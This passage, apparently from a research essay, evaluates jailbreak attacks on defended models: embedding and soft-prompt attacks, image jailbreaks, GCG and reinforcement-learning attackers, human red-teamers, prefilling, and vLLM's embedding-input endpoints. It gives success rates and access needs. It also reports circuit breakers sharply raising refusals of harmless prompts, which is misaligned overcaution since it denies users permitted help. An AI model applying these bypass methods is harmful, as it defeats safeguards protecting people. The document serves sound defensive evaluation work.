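Both attacks need gradients from the target model, which an API customer doesn't have. The customer would have to optimize an image on an open model and hope that it works on the closed one. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that, in a study of more than 40 models, images optimized to work across many requests rarely worked on other models. They transferred partially between models that started from identical weights but received somewhat different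 training. The team suggests that an image may have so many adjustable values that the search overfits to the model it runs on. GCG suffixes, by contrast, had transferred from open models to GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) presents an attack that needs gradients only from the vision encoder. If a provider built a closed model around a public encoder, an outsider might be able to compute those gradients without access to the rest of the model. The paper leaves transfer between different model designs to future work, so using this attack on closed models is plausible but untested.

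Attackers can use images against closed models in a simpler way. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński et al., 2026) tested four attacks that convey meaning through pictures on six frontier models. One attack, which spells out the request in a sequence of symbols with a legend, succeeded 40.9% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 10.7% for an equivalent text cipher. The attacks rely on gaps in safety training for pictures, so an embedding-space attack wouldn't measure this weakness.

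### Servers that accept embeddings, and tuning services

Some server software does accept soft prompts. vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, lets clients send embeddings in place of text through both of its main interfaces, according to its documentation page *Prompt Embedding Inputs*. In the chat interface, the vectors can appear in any message and at any position relative to the text. The operator has to turn this feature on with a flag, and the page warns against doing so for untrusted users because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the server. The warning doesn't mention jailbreaks, but following it also prevents untrusted users from sending soft prompts.

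NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings* describes a similar option in the company's server software, which relies on vLLM for it. NVIDIA gives privacy and caching as reasons to use it. In the privacy design, a separate proxy converts the user's text into embeddings, so the model server never receives the text. Users of such a service can still submit only text, but whoever controls the proxy can send the server any vectors.

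An API can accept embeddings without returning gradients, but an attacker may not need the API to get them. If the server runs an open-weight model, the attacker can download the same model, find a soft prompt locally and submit it. If the weights are private, the attacker could still try the random noise that Dubey and colleagues used. That method needs the embeddings of the original request but no gradients.

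A text filter offers little protection here. The operator could map each vector to its nearest token and check the resulting text, which would recover the request if the attacker had only slightly changed the embeddings of its tokens. But an unconstrained soft prompt would map to unrelated words.

Tuning services offer a less direct way to run these attacks. A prompt-tuning service would train a soft prompt on a customer's examples, as Lester and colleagues did, and attach it to later requests. If a customer uploaded refused requests paired with agreeing replies, the provider would in effect be running a universal attack, though it would see the examples and could reject them. This route also seems to be becoming less available, since Red Hat's documentation lists vLLM's option for serving such trained prompts as removed. A fine-tuning service lets the customer change the model's weights,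 which is typically more damaging than a soft prompt, so an embedding attack could understate the risk there.

### What the attack leaves out

Embedding attacks may overstate the risk of models reached only through an API. Schwinn and Geisler, who used one to break circuit breakers completely, consider the attack unrealistic for proprietary models. API users lack the access to embeddings that it requires, and the attack also bypasses the provider's safeguards. The attacker searches on their own machine, so no filter checks the request, no monitoring system logs hundreds of failed attempts, and nobody suspends the account.

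Some of these measures would hamper text attacks too. Li, Han and colleagues hired people to jailbreak Cygnet, the closed model with circuit breakers from Zou and colleagues' company, Gray Swan AI. Cygnet's chat window ended a conversation once the circuit breaker fired, while its API let the user continue. The attackers succeeded on 70.4% of requests before the circuit breaker fired and on a further 7.1% by continuing afterwards, so ending the conversation helped only a little. The attackers could send unlimited messages within their allotted time, so the study doesn't show what stricter account limits would achieve.

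Filters have fared badly against determined attackers. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested four detectors that check input for malicious instructions. An automated search that revised its text after each attempt succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth. The comparison with an API provider's filters is loose, because the detectors looked for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, and the attacker saw each detector's confidence score. A provider that checks for harmful content and reveals no score would be harder to attack. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as a limited layer of defense that blocks unsophisticated attacks.

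### Text attacks on the same defense

Soft prompts broke circuit breakers, and several teams have since attacked the defense with text. It did much worse against text than its first evaluation suggested, so the embedding attack was not misleading about the risk from API users.

The earliest challenge to the defense came in July 2024, within weeks of its release. In *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, Thompson and Sklar of the research group Confirm Labs pointed out that the optimized attacks in the original evaluation all tried to force the same kind of agreeing opening. They instead found text prompts that made the model start with the first step of a harmful answer. They called the weakness moderate.

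One reader objected that the researchers had tuned the opening on a single request and then tested it on that same request. A person or a second model also had to write the opening, and the reader thought a developer could easily train against such openings. The researchers replied that the opening that worked was only the fourth they had tried. They doubted that training could cover the huge range of possible openings, since they had seen no model come close.

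Both sides have a point. A single counterexample refutes a claim that a defense stops every attack, but it can't show how much harder the defense makes an attack, which was the reader's main interest. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) later filled part of this gap. It reports that openings tailored to the model raised the success rate of ordinary GCG to 14%, from 2% with the standard opening, although the two figures may cover different requests.

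A second attack in the Confirm Labs post worked better. It optimizes a text prompt so that the model's activations resemble those of a version of the model made more toxic. The post reports that this broke circuit breakers easily, even when the prompt had to read as fluent text. Finding the prompt requires white-box access, but a person could type it.

The post also found that circuit breakers raised Llama-3's refusal rate from 4% to 38.5% on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals. Zou and colleagues reported a refusal rate of 6.2%, but they measured it on ordinary conversations, where such prompts are rarer. Some of the robustness to text attacks may therefore come from refusing anything that sounds dangerous.

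*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks* keeps GCG's token swaps but drops the fixed target string. The attack samples the model's own answers, has a judge score them and favors swaps that make the harmful answers more likely. On 200 HarmBench requests, this raised the success rate against the circuit-breaker model from 2% to 23%. The rate reached 50% when the search started from a harmful answer that the undefended model had already given, counting only the requests where such an answer was available. The defended model often began to stutter late in its answers, so some of these successes may be of little use to an attacker.

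These three attacks all use gradients. Li, Han and colleagues gave experienced human attackers only a chat window, a choice of three randomness settings and 30 minutes per request. Up to three people tried each request separately, and an attempt counted as a success only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o approved it. The table compares the human attackers with six automated attacks on four defended versions of Llama-3-8B. The automated attacks count as successful if at least one of the six worked. DeRTa trains a model to refuse even partway through an answer.

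| Defense | Six automated attacks (%) | Human attackers (%) | Average time per human success (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers (RR) | 8.3 | 51.7 | 13.9 |
| LAT | 10.0 | 75.4 | 17.3 |
| DeRTa | 68.3 | 87.9 | 12.6 |
| Cygnet | 0.0 | 70.4 | 16.5 |

The zero for Cygnet comes from Zou and colleagues' own evaluation, which used only three of the six attacks and possibly different instructions to the model. Zou and colleagues claimed robustness only for single-turn prompts, but more than 90% of the successful human jailbreaks took several turns. The comparison therefore changes both the type of attacker and the number of turns. Bullwinkel and colleagues' 54.2% success rate for multi-turn conversations on the same released model suggests that the number of turns matters a lot.

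One human attacker wrote that the defended model produced gibberish "only on certain terms", so replacing or renaming those terms often worked. Others steered the conversation toward the answer in small, innocent steps. Both tactics fit what Zou and colleagues found in their own experiments, that robustness depended on how close a topic was to the training examples.

Even so, human attackers succeeded less often against circuit breakers than against the other three defenses, including Cygnet. The automated attacks had made Cygnet look safer than plain circuit breakers, and so had the original embedding attack, which succeeded 7.9% of the time against Cygnet and 9.6% against circuit breakers.

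Nasr and colleagues reached 100% on HarmBench requests, the highest success rate for a text attack. Their attacker was a language model without safety training, which wrote a prompt, received the reply and a score, and tried again, for five rounds per session. After 32 sessions per request, or 160 prompts, reinforcement learning adjusted the attacker's weights toward prompts that had scored well. The attacker also received the section of the circuit-breaker paper that describes the method.

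Someone with an ordinary account couldn't reproduce this attack exactly. It needs token probabilities as well as replies, because half of its score came from the probability the defended model assigned to a harmful target text. The attacker model was also private. But the attack uses no gradients, and every prompt it finds is ordinary text.

Nasr and colleagues group circuit breakers with defenses that train on existing attacks, and blame their failure on training against a fixed set. This doesn't quite fit RR, whose fixed set contains harmful answers rather than attack prompts.

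The four attacks compare as follows.

| Attack on circuit breakers | Access | Effort per request | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding attack, Schwinn and Geisler | Weights and gradients | A gradient search, then 20 outputs | 100 |
| GCG with a judge's scores | Weights and gradients | 500 steps with 512 candidate prompts each | 23 |
| Reinforcement learning, Nasr and colleagues | Replies and token probabilities | At least 160 prompts, plus training the attacker | 100 |
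| Human attackers, Li, Han and colleagues | Chat window | Up to 90 minutes of attackers' time | 51.7 |

The rates can't be used to rank the attacks, because the teams used different judges and different ways of counting. Comparing the resources each attack needs is more informative. The GCG variant scores about 256,000 candidate prompts per request. The embedding attack needs a tiny fraction of that computation and no human labor, but it requires the most access to the model. Human attackers need the least access, but Li, Han and colleagues estimate that they cost orders of magnitude more than automated attacks. That expense matters less to a malicious user than to an evaluator, because the user wants only a few answers, not answers to all 240 requests.

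The embedding attack exaggerated how easily an API customer could break circuit breakers, but the defense was also much weaker against text attacks than first reported. The text attacks in the first evaluation were more misleading than the embedding attack, since none succeeded on more than 7.5% of requests on Llama-3.

### Testing beyond the expected load

Li, Han and colleagues argue that evaluators should test defenses for critical uses against stronger threats than those expected in deployment, so they included two attacks that need white-box access. But they left out soft prompts, which they class with fine-tuning as changes to the model's internals. That grouping is debatable, because a soft prompt doesn't change the model's weights.

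Nasr and colleagues use a standard from computer security, which assumes that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. They argue that a defense shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of GPUs can break it in a day. By that standard, it doesn't help a defense's case that an attack needs 160 prompts or a long search.

Passing an embedding attack is reassuring because it is the harder test, just as a bridge that holds 80 tonnes will also hold 40. Failing one is less informative, since a bridge that collapses under 80 tonnes may still carry ordinary traffic safely. Nearly every open model fails under an embedding attack, so a provider learns little about its text interface from the failure.

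Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, though the defenses' designers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. A test that all 12 failed would therefore have been right about nearly all of them. But a provider still has to choose a defense, and such a test would hide real differences between them, like the one between circuit breakers and LAT in the human study.

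The stronger reason to test an API model against attacks its users can't currently run is that access can change. The provider might add image inputs, allow embedding inputs for a business customer or later release the weights, or someone might steal them. A defense that works only while attackers can't reach the embedding vectors depends on the provider's access controls. An evaluator who reports embedding results next to text results shows the provider how much the model's safety depends on those controls.

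### Open weights are a different case

Embedding attacks do not overstate the risk of a model that anyone can download, because the attacker faces no provider filters or account limits. The results of these attacks also matter more as open models improve. If open models trail closed ones by only several months, as Hossain and colleagues estimate, an ability that a company guards behind an API may soon be available in a model without those safeguards.

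An attacker may not use a soft prompt at all. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) describes a form of prefilling that takes one line of code and no optimization. On Qwen3-8B, its success rate was up to 80% higher than GCG's. Circuit breakers did well against prefilling in Zou and colleagues' evaluation, which is useful because it stops the attackers who make the least effort.

A more determined attacker can retrain the model, so a model that withstands every soft prompt could still lose its safeguards. For these models, an evaluator who relies on embedding attacks alone is more likely to underestimate the risk than overstate it.
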